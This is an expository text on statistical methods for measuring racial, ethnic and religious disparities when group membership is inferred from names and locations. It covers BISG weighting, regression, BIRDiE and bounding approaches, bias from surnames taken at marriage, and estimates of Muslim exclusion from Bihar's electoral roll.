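Weighting gives the right answer if outcomes are unrelated to group among people with the same name and place. This would be true of an automated decision if all the information it uses also goes into the group probabilities. A decision that ignores race can still fail this condition. If a lender's formula uses income, and Black applicants earn less than White neighbours with the same surname, approvals will still differ by race among them.

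Groups usually differ in the same direction among neighbours as they do overall, so weighting usually underestimates gaps, as it did in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data.

More data does not correct this bias. Simulations in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) show that uncertainty in BISG's probabilities generally adds little to the variance of the estimated gap. An estimate from millions of records can therefore be very precise and still be wrong.

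### Regressing the outcome on the probability

Another method is to fit a straight line that relates the outcome to the group probability, then read off its values at 0% and 100%. In the example above, the approval rate is 42% where the probability of being in the majority is 30%, and 58% where it is 70%. Approval rises by 16 points as the probability rises by 40, so it would rise by 40 points between 0% and 100%, which matches the true gap.

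The regression works here because place affects approval only through the make-up of the neighbourhood. It assumes that name and place don't help predict the outcome once a person's true group is known. Weighting instead assumes that, among people with the same name and place, the outcome is unrelated to group.

The table shows estimates from both methods, and from hard labels that assign each applicant to the larger group in their neighbourhood, for the same two neighbourhoods under four lending policies. All figures are percentage-point gaps in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

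| Lending policy | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Approve 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority in both areas | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |
| Rich area: 80% of the majority, 60% of the minority. Poor area: 50% and 30% | 32 | 38 | 15.2 | 95 |
| Rich area: 70% of the majority, 80% of the minority. Poor area: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |

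The estimate of 250 points is impossible, because it would require an approval rate of 175% for the majority and −75% for the minority. In real data the distortion is usually smaller, so an analyst may not notice it.

Fisher and colleagues adapted this regression to credit approval. To avoid assuming that approval is unrelated to address, one option they use is to infer race from the surname alone. The resulting estimate varies more by chance because a surname alone gives less information about race. They also adjusted the assumed racial make-up of applicants according to income, since census proportions fit mortgage applicants poorly.

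In the Los Angeles mortgage test, the method cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2, compared with weighting by standard census proportions. Part of that gain comes from using better proportions. The method also had an advantage because the test's surnames were random within each racial group, which automatically satisfied its assumption.

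Replacing the probabilities in such a regression with hard labels attenuates the estimated gap again. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, shows that an analyst can calculate this distortion without knowing anyone's true group. With two groups and no other variables, the analyst can use the earlier attenuation formula, replacing each label's predictive value with the average probability that people given that label belong to that group.

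Hard labels can also make the result look more certain than it is. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval from hard labels was 39% narrower than the correct one but contained the true value only 1% of the time.

### BIRDiE and the two-surname example

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE) to correct the bias of estimates based on BISG. The method compares people with different surnames in the same place. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. It lets outcomes vary by place, which the simple regression does not, and by race among neighbours with the same surname, which weighting does not.

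Suppose a town has only Black and White residents and two surnames, Alder and Birch. Black people make up 90% of the Alders and 20% of the Birches. The voter file shows that 75% of the Alders and 40% of the Birches are registered as Democrats. Let *B* be the share of Black residents who are Democrats and *W* the share of White residents. If surname is unrelated to party within each race, then:

- Alders: 0.9*B* + 0.1*W* = 75%
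- Birches: 0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 40%

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.7 × (*B* − *W*) = 35%, so the gap is 50 points. The full solution is *B* = 80% and *W* = 30%. If the town has equal numbers of Alders and Birches, weighting gives a gap of only 24.7 points. Labelling every Alder Black and every Birch White gives a gap of 35 points.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, each with its own equation, but only a few racial groups. The equations never agree exactly, and solving them by ordinary regression can give rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that rules out such values. For large files, it works as follows:

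1. It starts with a guess at each group's rate.
2. It uses each person's outcome to update their group probabilities.
3. It recalculates the rates by weighting people by the updated probabilities.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the rates stop changing.

In the example's solution, a Birch who is a Democrat has a 40% probability of being Black, up from 20%. For a Birch who is not a Democrat, the probability falls to about 7%. Weighting by these updated probabilities gives the correct rates because they account for how party is related to race.

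The analyst also chooses how much rates can vary between places. BIRDiE can estimate one rate per group for the whole population or a separate rate per group in each place. An intermediate option pulls the estimates for places with little data towards the overall pattern.

The result can be wrong if surnames predict the outcome for reasons other than race. Suppose Birches of both races are five points less likely to be Democrats than the example assumes. Then 35% of Birches are Democrats, and the equations give a gap of 57 points, but the true gap is about 54. The error is larger when surnames are less distinctive. If 60% of Alders and 40% of Birches were Black, the same five-point difference would give an estimate of 75 points, but the true gap would be 51.

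McCartan and colleagues describe several ways the assumption can fail. Employers may discriminate against people with particular names, or a political campaign may use surnames to decide whom to contact. A broad category such as Asian also combines people whose surnames indicate different national origins, and national origin may be related to income. The assumption can also fail for women who took a husband's surname.

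Adding first names can make BIRDiE's estimates worse even if it improves predictions of race. Parents choose first names, so first names may be more closely related to social class than surnames. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to prioritize calibration over predictive accuracy.

### Testing BIRDiE on North Carolina voters

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on one million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They drew the sample from the October 2022 voter file after excluding the 22% of records that had no race listed or did not match a commercial file with more precise locations. The table shows how much more likely Black voters were than White voters to be registered as Democrats.

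| Method | Black–White gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighting by BISG probability | 24.1 points |
| Most probable race | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, separate rates in each census tract | 47.9 points |
| BIRDiE, rates partly shared between tracts | 48.5 points |

The better version of BIRDiE removed 80% of the weighted estimator's error, though its estimate was still 6.1 points too low. Weighting did badly because Black and White neighbours with the same surname often belong to different parties. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors, so BIRDiE offered little improvement.

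BIRDiE also did better when the analysis separated people who voted in 2020 from those who did not. The weighted and hard-label estimates of party registration for Black voters within these groups were all wrong by more than ten percentage points. A summary measure of error across all races and parties was about 0.05 for BIRDiE, 0.15 for hard labels and 0.20 for weighting.

An analyst without self-reported race data cannot fully test BIRDiE's assumption, but can check for one likely violation. McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin, then checked whether these groups were correlated with party after accounting for race and place. Voters with surnames such as Smith and Williams were slightly more Republican than the model predicted, and those with surnames typical of later European immigrants were slightly less so. Most of the correlations were only about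 0.01.

Letting registration rates differ between the nine surname groups changed the estimates by an average of one percentage point and a maximum of 3.6 points. Surname origin therefore probably explains little of BIRDiE's remaining error in the Black–White gap. But changes of this size would matter much more in a study of loan approval if the true gap were only two points.

### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction

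McCartan and colleagues then used BIRDiE to study the US tax deduction for mortgage interest. Homeowners can claim it only if they itemise their deductions, and about 90% of taxpayers take a standard deduction instead. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, so the researchers took a random 10% of individual returns for 2019, about 17.1 million, and inferred the race of each return's main filer.

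| Group | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants | Average across all filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 | $1,400 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 | $600 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 | $600 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 | $2,100 |

Black filers are less likely to have mortgages, which can account for the lower share who claim the deduction. Mortgage-holding does not fully explain the lower share among Hispanic filers, which is 2.5 percentage points below what it would be if Hispanic mortgage-holders claimed as often as White ones. Asian filers claim more often than their mortgage-holding would predict.

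These estimates cannot be checked against self-reported race. The figures for Asian filers may be the least reliable, because their surnames often indicate a particular national origin. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general, and people with higher incomes may have larger mortgages. If so, surname and deduction would be related even among Asian filers in the same place.

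### What the records alone can establish

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, ask what an analyst can conclude without assuming how group and outcome are related. The analyst has a lender's records, which give names, places and outcomes, and the census, which gives names, places and groups. Neither source contains both group and outcome.

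Suppose 100 applicants share a name and a place, 30 of them belong to a minority and the lender approves 60. The two sources supply all the totals in this table but none of its four inner cells:

| | Minority | Majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 60 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Any one of the four missing numbers would determine the other three, but the totals alone do not determine any of them. The lender might have approved all 30 minority applicants and 30 of the 70 majority applicants, or no minority applicants and 60 from the majority. The gap, measured as the majority's approval rate minus the minority's, could be anything from −57 to +86 percentage points. Weighting supplies a missing number by assuming that 30% of the approved applicants, or 18, belong to the minority.

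Kallus and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind cannot identify a single value for the gap, except in special cases, such as when name and place perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. Otherwise the analyst must either make a further assumption, such as the one behind weighting, or report a range.

For two groups, formulas give the smallest and largest gaps that fit the records. For each name and place, the smallest possible number of approved minority members is the minority's size plus the number approved minus the total number of people, or zero if that is negative. The largest possible number is the lower of the minority's size and the number approved. Adding up each extreme across all names and places gives the range.

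The range is narrow when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose one area has 95 minority and 5 majority applicants, and another has the reverse. The lender approves 60 people in the first area and 80 in the second. It must have approved between 55 and 65 of the 100 minority applicants, and between 75 and 85 of the 100 majority applicants. The majority's approval rate was therefore between 10 and 30 percentage points higher.

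Real data are often less informative. When Kallus and colleagues inferred race from applicants' location and income in a mortgage study, the ranges were quite wide. In a study of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, genetic data predicted race much better and gave narrower ranges. A wide range still shows that a single estimate from the same records depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Bracketing the racial gap in US tax audits

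*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gets a narrower range by using weaker assumptions than a single estimate needs. It compares how often the IRS audited Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014, and infers race from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

They calculated the gap by both weighting and regression. They prove that if the probabilities are calibrated, the true gap lies between the two estimates under two conditions:

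- Among people with the same probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others, on average.
- Among people of the same race, those with a higher probability of being Black face at least as many audits, on average.

Weighting then understates the gap and regression overstates it. If both relationships are reversed, weighting overstates the gap and regression understates it, so the true gap still lies between the two estimates. If only one is reversed, the true gap can lie outside that range. In the last row of the lending table, for example, weighting gives 18.4 points and regression gives 115, while the true gap is 10.

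Both conditions are plausible for tax audits. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried people may face more audits because of the rules on claiming children. Name and neighbourhood reveal only part of this difference. Distinctively Black names are also associated with lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income taxpayers more often.

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Weighting gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted gap is 0.81 to 0.82 points, so the choice of method affects the estimate far more than sampling error does.

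The less restrictive bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not even show which group faced more audits, partly because the IRS audited only about one return in 190. With so few audits, the audited people in a neighbourhood where both groups live could all belong to either group.

Elzayn and colleagues checked the two conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the estimated gap was between 1.95 and 2.89 percentage points.

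The upper bound is less certain for people who did not claim the credit, for whom the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points. The North Carolina data did not clearly show that this group met the condition under which regression overestimates the gap, and the true gap in that sample was slightly larger than the regression estimate. The upper bound may also fail for higher-income taxpayers and for couples who claimed the credit on a joint return.

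The same approach can test whether predictive models make more errors for one group than for another. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) shows that weighting and regression can together bound this gap from above and below if similar conditions hold.

### How wrong could the probabilities be?

When no such conditions are credible, an analyst can calculate how the result would change under different errors in the probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for algorithms that guide medical decisions and applies it to one that informs osteoporosis treatment.

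One of their measures is the false-negative rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the algorithm misses. To estimate this rate for Black patients, each patient is weighted by their probability of being Black. The estimate is accurate if these probabilities are right on average both among the patients the algorithm misses and among those it identifies. The probabilities can be right on average for all patients combined but too low in one group and too high in the other.

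Suppose the algorithm misses 20% of all patients with the condition, and Black patients make up 10% of those who have it. Weighting gives a false-negative rate of 25% for Black patients. Now suppose the probabilities of being Black are, on average, two percentage points too low among missed patients and half a point too high among the rest. These errors cancel out overall, but the true rate for Black patients is 29%. The two-point error among missed patients becomes a four-point error in the rate because it applies to all of them, and only a small share of them are Black.

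Wastvedt and colleagues have the analyst choose a plausible range for each of the two average errors, then report the lowest and highest results. They also repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to account for sampling error. The method does not show which errors are plausible, and if the chosen ranges are too narrow, the reported range may not contain the true value.

### Correcting with a validation sample

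A validation sample can supply the missing link between group and outcome. If an analyst knows the outcomes and self-reported groups of some people, a simple correction is:

corrected gap = weighted gap in all records + (self-reported gap in sample − weighted gap in sample)

Suppose weighting gives a gap of 5 points in the full records. In the sample, the gap is 11 points by self-reported group but 6 by weighting. The correction adds this 5-point difference to the gap in the full records, for an estimate of 10 points.

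This removes the bias if the sample is representative, but it makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people includes 200 minority members, and the true approval rates are 70% for the majority and 60% for the minority. The gap calculated from the sample's self-reports alone has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. If only 50 people in the sample belong to the minority, the margin is about 14 points. Halving either margin takes a sample four times as large.

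Combining the sample with the full records can reduce the margin of error if the group probabilities are accurate. Chance variation in the sample then tends to move the two gaps measured there in the same direction, so the difference between them is more stable. If the probabilities are poor, the full records add little, and the corrected estimate is about as uncertain as an estimate from the sample alone.

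A cheaper sample might contain names, places and self-reported groups but no outcomes. An analyst can use it to recalibrate the probabilities, but not to measure the bias that remains in weighted estimates even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

The greater danger is that the sample differs from the population. Wastvedt and colleagues note that self-reported race is often missing from health records, and not at random. Suppose weighting understates a gap by 5 points among people who report their race, but by only 1 point among everyone else. Adding 5 points to the estimate for everyone else would then overstate their gap by 4 points.

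The North Carolina match in the audit study carried this risk because it included only registered voters in one state and linked only 47% of the records. Elzayn and colleagues reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the US population on characteristics such as income, but this cannot correct for differences in characteristics missing from the data. They found similar results in six other states, although those matches were less complete.

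For their main estimates, they used the sample only to check the direction of two relationships, which is more likely to hold nationwide than the exact size of a correction. Separately, they used the sample to recalibrate the probabilities, and the estimated audit gap changed little.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods' assumptions, requirements and likely failures. All the methods except sensitivity analysis and the validation-sample correction also depend on accurate group probabilities or labels.

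| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Likely direction of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Labelling errors are rare | Names, usually places, and outcomes | Too small from attenuation, but too large if mislabelled people differ enough from the rest of their group |
| Weighting | Outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same name and place | Group probabilities and outcomes | Usually too small; too large if the disadvantaged group does better among neighbours |
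| Regression on probabilities | Outcome is unrelated to name and place within each group | Group probabilities and outcomes | Too large if places or names typical of the disadvantaged group have worse outcomes within each group |
| BIRDiE | Outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same group and place | Surnames, places, group probabilities and outcomes | Either way; more sensitive when surnames are not distinctive |
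| Bounds of Kallus and colleagues | None about how group and outcome are related | Group probabilities and outcomes | Range often too wide to show which group does better |
| Bracketing by weighting and regression | Both relationships run in the same direction | Group probabilities and outcomes, plus evidence on the two directions | Truth may lie outside the range, on either side |
| Sensitivity analysis | Errors in the probabilities stay within a chosen range | Group probabilities, outcomes and a judgement about likely errors | Truth may lie outside the range if the chosen errors are too small |
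| Validation-sample correction | Weighting has the same bias in the sample as in the population | A sample with names, places, outcomes and self-reported groups | Imprecise in small samples; wrong in either direction if the sample is unrepresentative |

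## Surnames taken at marriage: an error that corrections do not remove

BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Taking a spouse's surname can violate that assumption. If an Asian woman named Nguyen marries a White man named Miller and takes his surname, BISG will probably treat her as White. Asian women with White husbands tend to vote and register differently from other Asian women, so surname and politics are related among Asian women in the same place.

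In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of Americans in opposite-sex marriages, 79% of wives had taken their husband's surname, 14% had kept their own and 5% had hyphenated the two. Only 5% of husbands had taken their wife's. Hispanic wives were more likely to keep their own name (30%) than White (10%) or Black wives (9%), and the sample had too few Asian wives for a separate figure.

Taking a husband's surname causes errors in BISG mainly when he belongs to a different group from his wife. According to Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia*, 36% of newly married Asian women had a spouse of another race or ethnicity in 2015, compared with 21% of newly married Asian men. Among Hispanic newlyweds, the figures were 28% for women and 26% for men. Among all married Hispanic women, about one in four had a non-Hispanic husband in 2024, according to the Women's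 Institute for Science, Equity and Race's *Equality Without Exceptions*.

People who compile surname lists have known about this problem for decades. When Word and Perkins (1996) measured the Hispanic share of each surname for *Building a Spanish Surname List for the 1990's*, they left out every woman who had ever married. This raised the Hispanic share for Garcia from 91.0% to 94.5%. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum used women's maiden names to build their Asian lists. These steps make a list more accurate, but an analyst who applies it to a voter file still looks up each woman's current surname.

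### Women are harder to classify than men

Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the consequences in the voter files of six US states that record self-reported race. The files do not show marriages, so Dasanaike inferred couples from shared addresses. Because both partners had reported their race, Dasanaike could compare women of the same race whose partners differed in race.

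Inference from names and places correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men. Among Hispanic voters, it correctly classified 79.0% of women and 85.8% of men. Brothers and sisters inherit the same surname, so mixed parentage should affect both sexes about equally. Surname changes at marriage are the most obvious reason for the gap between women and men.

Argyle and Barber (2022) reported the same pattern from an earlier test in the *Supplemental Materials* to their study of BISG. The table shows the percentage of each group that BISG misclassified.

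| Self-reported group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 6% |
| Black | 42% | 45% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 11% |
| Asian | 54% | 39% |

Hispanic men marry non-Hispanic partners almost as often as Hispanic women do, but they rarely change their surnames, so BISG misclassifies fewer of them.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

Dasanaike found that the women whom BISG misses differ greatly in their politics from other women of their race, so leaving them out changes the group's average. The first two columns of figures below give Democrats as a percentage of women registered with either major party. The last two give turnout in 2024.

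| Race of partner | Asian women: Democrats | Hispanic women: Democrats | Asian women: turnout | Hispanic women: turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 35.4% | 42.6% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Same as the woman's | 51.9% | 48.3% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| Black | 80.0% | 80.2% | – | – |

The partners in these mixed couples are most often White. BISG assigns many of the women to the White group, so its estimate for Asian women relies too heavily on those with Asian partners or no partner. As a result, BISG makes Asian women look more Democratic and less likely to vote than they are.

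The voter files cannot show whether Asian women who marry White men already had different politics or were influenced by their husbands, but the estimate is biased in either case.

The choice to change names may add to the problem. Pew Research Center found that 20% of Democratic wives had kept their own surname, compared with 10% of Republican wives. If the same is true of Asian women with White husbands, the women BISG fails to identify as Asian are more likely to be Republican than those who kept an Asian surname.

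### Calculating the bias

Dasanaike derives an expression for the bias that married surnames cause in a probability-weighted estimate. A simplified version shows how it works. Call the women who took the surname of a husband from another group "renamed women":

bias = (renamed women's share of the group's women − their share of the group's total weight) × (other women's average outcome − renamed women's average outcome)

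The first bracket measures how far the estimate under-represents renamed women. If BISG gave them the same average probability as other women in the group, their share of the weight would match their share of the women, and the bias would be zero. The second bracket measures how much their outcomes differ from the other women's. If they don't differ, the bias is also zero, however badly BISG classifies renamed women.

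Suppose 130 of 1,000 Asian women took a new surname at marriage. BISG gives these women an average probability of 15% of being Asian, so together they count as 19.5 women. It gives the other 870 an average of 65%, so they count as 565.5. The women who changed their surname are 13% of the group but have 3.3% of the weight.

Suppose that 35.4% of the renamed women are Democrats, as among Asian women with White partners, and that 51.9% of the others are, as among those with Asian partners. The true Democratic share is then 49.8%, but the weighted estimate is 51.4%, a bias of (13% − 3.3%) × (51.9 − 35.4), or 1.6 percentage points. For turnout, the corresponding rates are 85.1% and 75.1%, which makes the estimate about one point too low.

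The shares and probabilities in this example are invented, but the result is realistic. Dasanaike's expression also predicts a bias of 1.6 points in the Democratic share of Asian women across the three of the six states that register voters by party, which is most of the bias from how the method classifies Asian women themselves. BISG also counts white women who take an Asian husband's surname partly as Asian, which causes a separate error.

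### Larger errors where the group is small

Asian women are more likely to marry a man of another race in places with few Asian residents, because they have fewer potential Asian husbands there. Pew Research Center found that 47% of Asian newlyweds outside metropolitan areas had married someone who was not Asian, compared with 28% in metropolitan areas. If the share of renamed women in the example rises from 13% to 35% and nothing else changes, the bias rises from 1.6 to about 4 points.

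Dasanaike combined the expression with census survey data on intermarriage to predict the bias for Asian women in every state.

| State | Predicted bias in Democratic share | Predicted bias in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia | +3.0 to +4.1 points | −2.6 to −3.9 points |
| California | +0.9 points | −0.8 points |
| New York | +0.7 points | −0.6 points |

A comparison of these states could therefore find a political difference between their Asian women that is partly an effect of intermarriage. This is hard to check with surveys, because they include the fewest Asian and Hispanic respondents in the states where the predicted bias is largest.

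In the six states that record race, the predicted bias matched the observed bias reasonably well. Across combinations of state, age group and race, the correlation between the two was 0.83 for the Democratic share and 0.72 for turnout. It is not known whether the states in the table follow the same pattern, because the prediction for each depends on political differences measured elsewhere.

The bias may also grow over time. Among newly married Asian women in 2015, 54% of those born in the United States had married someone who was not Asian, compared with 31% of immigrants.

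### BIRDiE makes the gender gap larger

BIRDiE did not remove the bias. Dasanaike used it to estimate how much more Democratic women are than men among Asian registered voters. The gap is 5.2 percentage points by self-reported race, but BIRDiE's estimate is 9.4 points.

BIRDiE overstated the Democratic share of Asian men by 3.4 points, so surname changes at marriage are not its only source of error. But it overstated the share of Asian women by 7.5 points, which made the estimated gender gap 4.1 points too large. It overstated the gap in all three states with party registration.

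For turnout, the error was in the opposite direction, and BIRDiE underestimated the gender gap. It estimated a gap of 2.3 points for Asian voters, compared with a true gap of 4.0, and 5.2 points for Hispanic voters, compared with 5.9. The estimate for Asian voters was too low in all six states.

The simple expression predicts that married surnames would inflate the partisan gap by 1.4 points, but BIRDiE's error is 4.2 points. One likely reason is that BIRDiE uses each person's outcome to update their group probability. Suppose a woman named Miller is Asian and a registered Republican. BIRDiE has estimated that Asian women lean more Democratic than White women, so her registration further raises the estimated probability that she is White. This reduces her weight in the estimate for Asian women again, which makes that estimate still more Democratic.

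The bias also affects comparisons among Asian voters. BIRDiE understated how much their partisan gender gap narrows with age, and how much Asian women in mostly White neighbourhoods differ politically from Asian women elsewhere.

### Maiden names and missing names

The most direct correction is to replace the married surname with the maiden name. Some American women keep their maiden name as a middle name, so a voter file may list the woman in the opening example as Linh Nguyen Miller. In North Carolina, using maiden names made classification up to four times as accurate for women married to someone of another race. It did little harm to accuracy for women whose married surname already indicated the right race.

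When no maiden name is available, an analyst can ignore the surname of any woman who shares it with a partner and infer her race from the remaining information. The table shows how much BIRDiE still overstated the partisan gender gap among Asian voters after each correction.

| Surname used for women | Overstatement of the gap |
|---|---|
| Current surname | 4.2 points |
| Maiden name, for women with an inferred partner | 2.8 points |
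| Maiden name, including for women with no inferred partner | 2.1 points |
| Maiden name if available, otherwise no surname for women who share one with a partner | 1.2 points |

Dropping surnames gives the best estimate of this gap but makes many individual predictions worse. It improves predictions for women whose partner is of another race, but it discards good evidence about a woman named Nguyen whose husband is also Asian. The group estimate can still improve, because losing that evidence distorts it less than treating a White husband's surname as evidence of his wife's race.

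Dropping surnames also brought the estimated gender gap in turnout closer to the true figure for Asian voters (4.4 points, against a true 4.0) and Hispanic voters (6.1, against 5.9). But for Black voters, the error grew from −0.3 to −1.0 points. Black women mostly have Black partners, so their married surnames are usually informative about their race.

Dasanaike also tried a compromise that keeps the married surname but treats it as evidence about the partner's race. This improved individual predictions only slightly and did not improve BIRDiE's estimates. No single correction is best for every group and purpose, so Dasanaike recommends that researchers report how much their results change when they replace or omit married surnames.

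### Turnout across the United States

Married surnames can also change published findings. Using a data company's inferences of each voter's race, Stauffer and Fraga reported in 2022 that the gender gap in turnout (women's turnout minus men's) was smallest among White voters. Dasanaike repeated their analysis with national voter files from the 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018 elections, using BIRDiE to estimate the gap in each congressional district.

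| Group | Gap with current surnames | Gap without married surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Latino | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

Both gaps look almost as small as the White gap of 0.7 points when current surnames are used. The Asian gap is nearly four times as large without married surnames. This corrected figure is credible because the same method gave an Asian gap of 3.8 points in the states that record race, where the true gap was 3.7. Using maiden names moved the estimates in the same direction but by less, because maiden names appear as middle names only in some states.

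Stauffer and Fraga's conclusion therefore still holds, and it now has stronger support. But a researcher who had asked whether Asian voters have an unusually small gender gap would have got the wrong answer.

### The limits of inferring couples from addresses

A shared address is an imperfect guide to who is married. Two voters of similar age with the same surname could be siblings, and two with different surnames could be housemates. The method cannot find a husband who is not registered to vote, including one who is not a citizen. It also misses divorced or widowed women who still use a former husband's surname. This probably explains part of the improvement from 2.8 to 2.1 points when Dasanaike looked for maiden names among women with no inferred partner.

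Missed couples make the repairs less effective, because an analyst cannot drop a shared surname without knowing that a woman shares it. They could also distort the comparison by partner's race if couples in which both partners are registered differ from other couples. The state predictions are somewhat reassuring, because they take intermarriage rates from a census survey that records marriages directly and still track the bias in the voter files.

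### In Lebanon, the address misleads

Lebanese women keep their own surname when they marry, but the state moves their civil registration to their husband's locality, where they vote. A Greek Catholic woman who marries a Maronite may therefore appear in the register of an overwhelmingly Maronite village under her own family's surname.

The Lebanese register records each voter's own sect and the sect of the list on which they are registered, so Dasanaike did not have to infer couples for this test. Among the seven largest sects, 10.1% of women were on another sect's list, compared with 1.5% of men. The share of women on another sect's list rose through the ages at which most marry. Most marriages across sects were between Christian sects, especially into Maronite families.

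The table gives the percentage of voters whose sect each method identified correctly. The first column uses predictions from *ℓBISG*, which combines name and locality.

| Voters | Name and locality | Name only | Locality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86.6% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| All women | 82.6% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Women on their own sect's list | 88.6% | 68.8% | 87.2% |
| Women on another sect's list | 29.4% | 52.0% | 16.8% |

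For women on another sect's list, adding the locality cuts accuracy from 52.0% to 29.4%. These women account for the whole difference in accuracy between the sexes, since the combined method classifies women on their own sect's list slightly better than it does men.

Ignoring locality for all women would create more errors than it fixes. It would correct the labels of a net total of about 41,000 women on another sect's list, but about 318,000 women on their own sect's list would lose a correct label. The register does not record marital status, so an analyst without data on sect cannot tell which women have moved to a husband's locality.

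Language models that see only a name avoid this error in Lebanon, but in the United States they are as prone as BISG to misclassifying women who take their husband's surname. Dasanaike expects similar errors wherever one spouse takes on a marker of the other's group, including when researchers infer religion from names. The size of the error depends on how many people marry across groups, so it should be small for religion in India, where interfaith marriage is rare.

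## Religious gaps in India measured with inferred religion

Since June 2025 the Election Commission of India has been rebuilding the country's electoral rolls through an exercise called the Special Intensive Revision. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) reports that over 130 million names were removed. Critics say that Muslims were removed disproportionately often. The rolls do not record religion, so testing that claim directly requires inferring religion from names.

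### Three estimates from one list in Bihar

The revision began in Bihar, where the draft roll of August 2025 left out about 6.5 million people. The political scientist and activist Yogendra Yadav and his colleague Rahul Shastri wrote that Muslims were 24.7% of those excluded, compared with 16.9% of the state's population in the 2011 census. Their article, quoted in Reactionary International's *Are Muslims being deleted disproportionately from Bihar’s voter list?*, attributes the figure to "name recognition software". The Wire's *The Rate of Exclusion For Muslims Higher in Election Commission's Final Bihar* gives the counts behind the figure but does not name the software or report its accuracy.

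Two other news organisations classified names from the same exclusions and found far fewer Muslims. Both used the classifier by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi.

| Analysis | People analysed | Muslim share | How names were classified | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and Shastri; The Wire | 6.58 million | 24.7% | Unnamed software | None |
| The Hindu's *Parsing Bihar* (2025) | 5.28 million | 18.4% | Muslim if the model gave a "very high probability" | "High", with random manual checks |
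| Scroll | 6.49 million | 16.3% | Muslim if the score for the voter's and a relative's names passed a cut-off | None |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 570,000 people. Cut-offs may explain part of this gap. The classifier gives Muslim names a score above zero, but Scroll required a score of 0.3 in most of the state. This avoids some false positives but misses Muslims with ambiguous names. The Hindu required a very high probability, which would have the same effect.

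Scroll lowered its cut-off to zero in Seemanchal, an eastern region where Muslims make up between 38% and 68% of the population, depending on the district. It still found that Hindus there were over-represented among those excluded. In Araria district, Hindus were 57% of the population but 65.4% of those excluded. The stricter cut-off used elsewhere could have hidden an excess of Muslims, but it cannot explain the Seemanchal result.

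Comparing districts without inferring individuals' religion can mislead about who was excluded. The Quint found higher deletion rates in districts with larger Muslim populations. Scroll had found the same in five such districts, but its later analysis of names showed that Hindus were over-represented among the people excluded in four of them.

In an October 2025 affidavit to the Supreme Court, the Election Commission rejected the claim of disproportionate exclusion. According to The Wire, it argued that the estimates came from software whose "accuracy or appropriateness cannot be commented upon". The Commission added that its database does not record religion, and that the 6.5 million people had died, moved permanently or registered in more than one place. Its lawyer called the software's accuracy doubtful, according to Deccan Herald. The doubt is reasonable when the software is unnamed,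 but the Commission cannot use a database without religion to show that the exclusions were proportionate.

### How much mislabelling would explain the excess?

Suppose the software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, rates that good classifiers of Muslim names can reach. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives:

corrected share = (24.7% − 2%) ÷ (95% + 98% − 100%) = 24.4%

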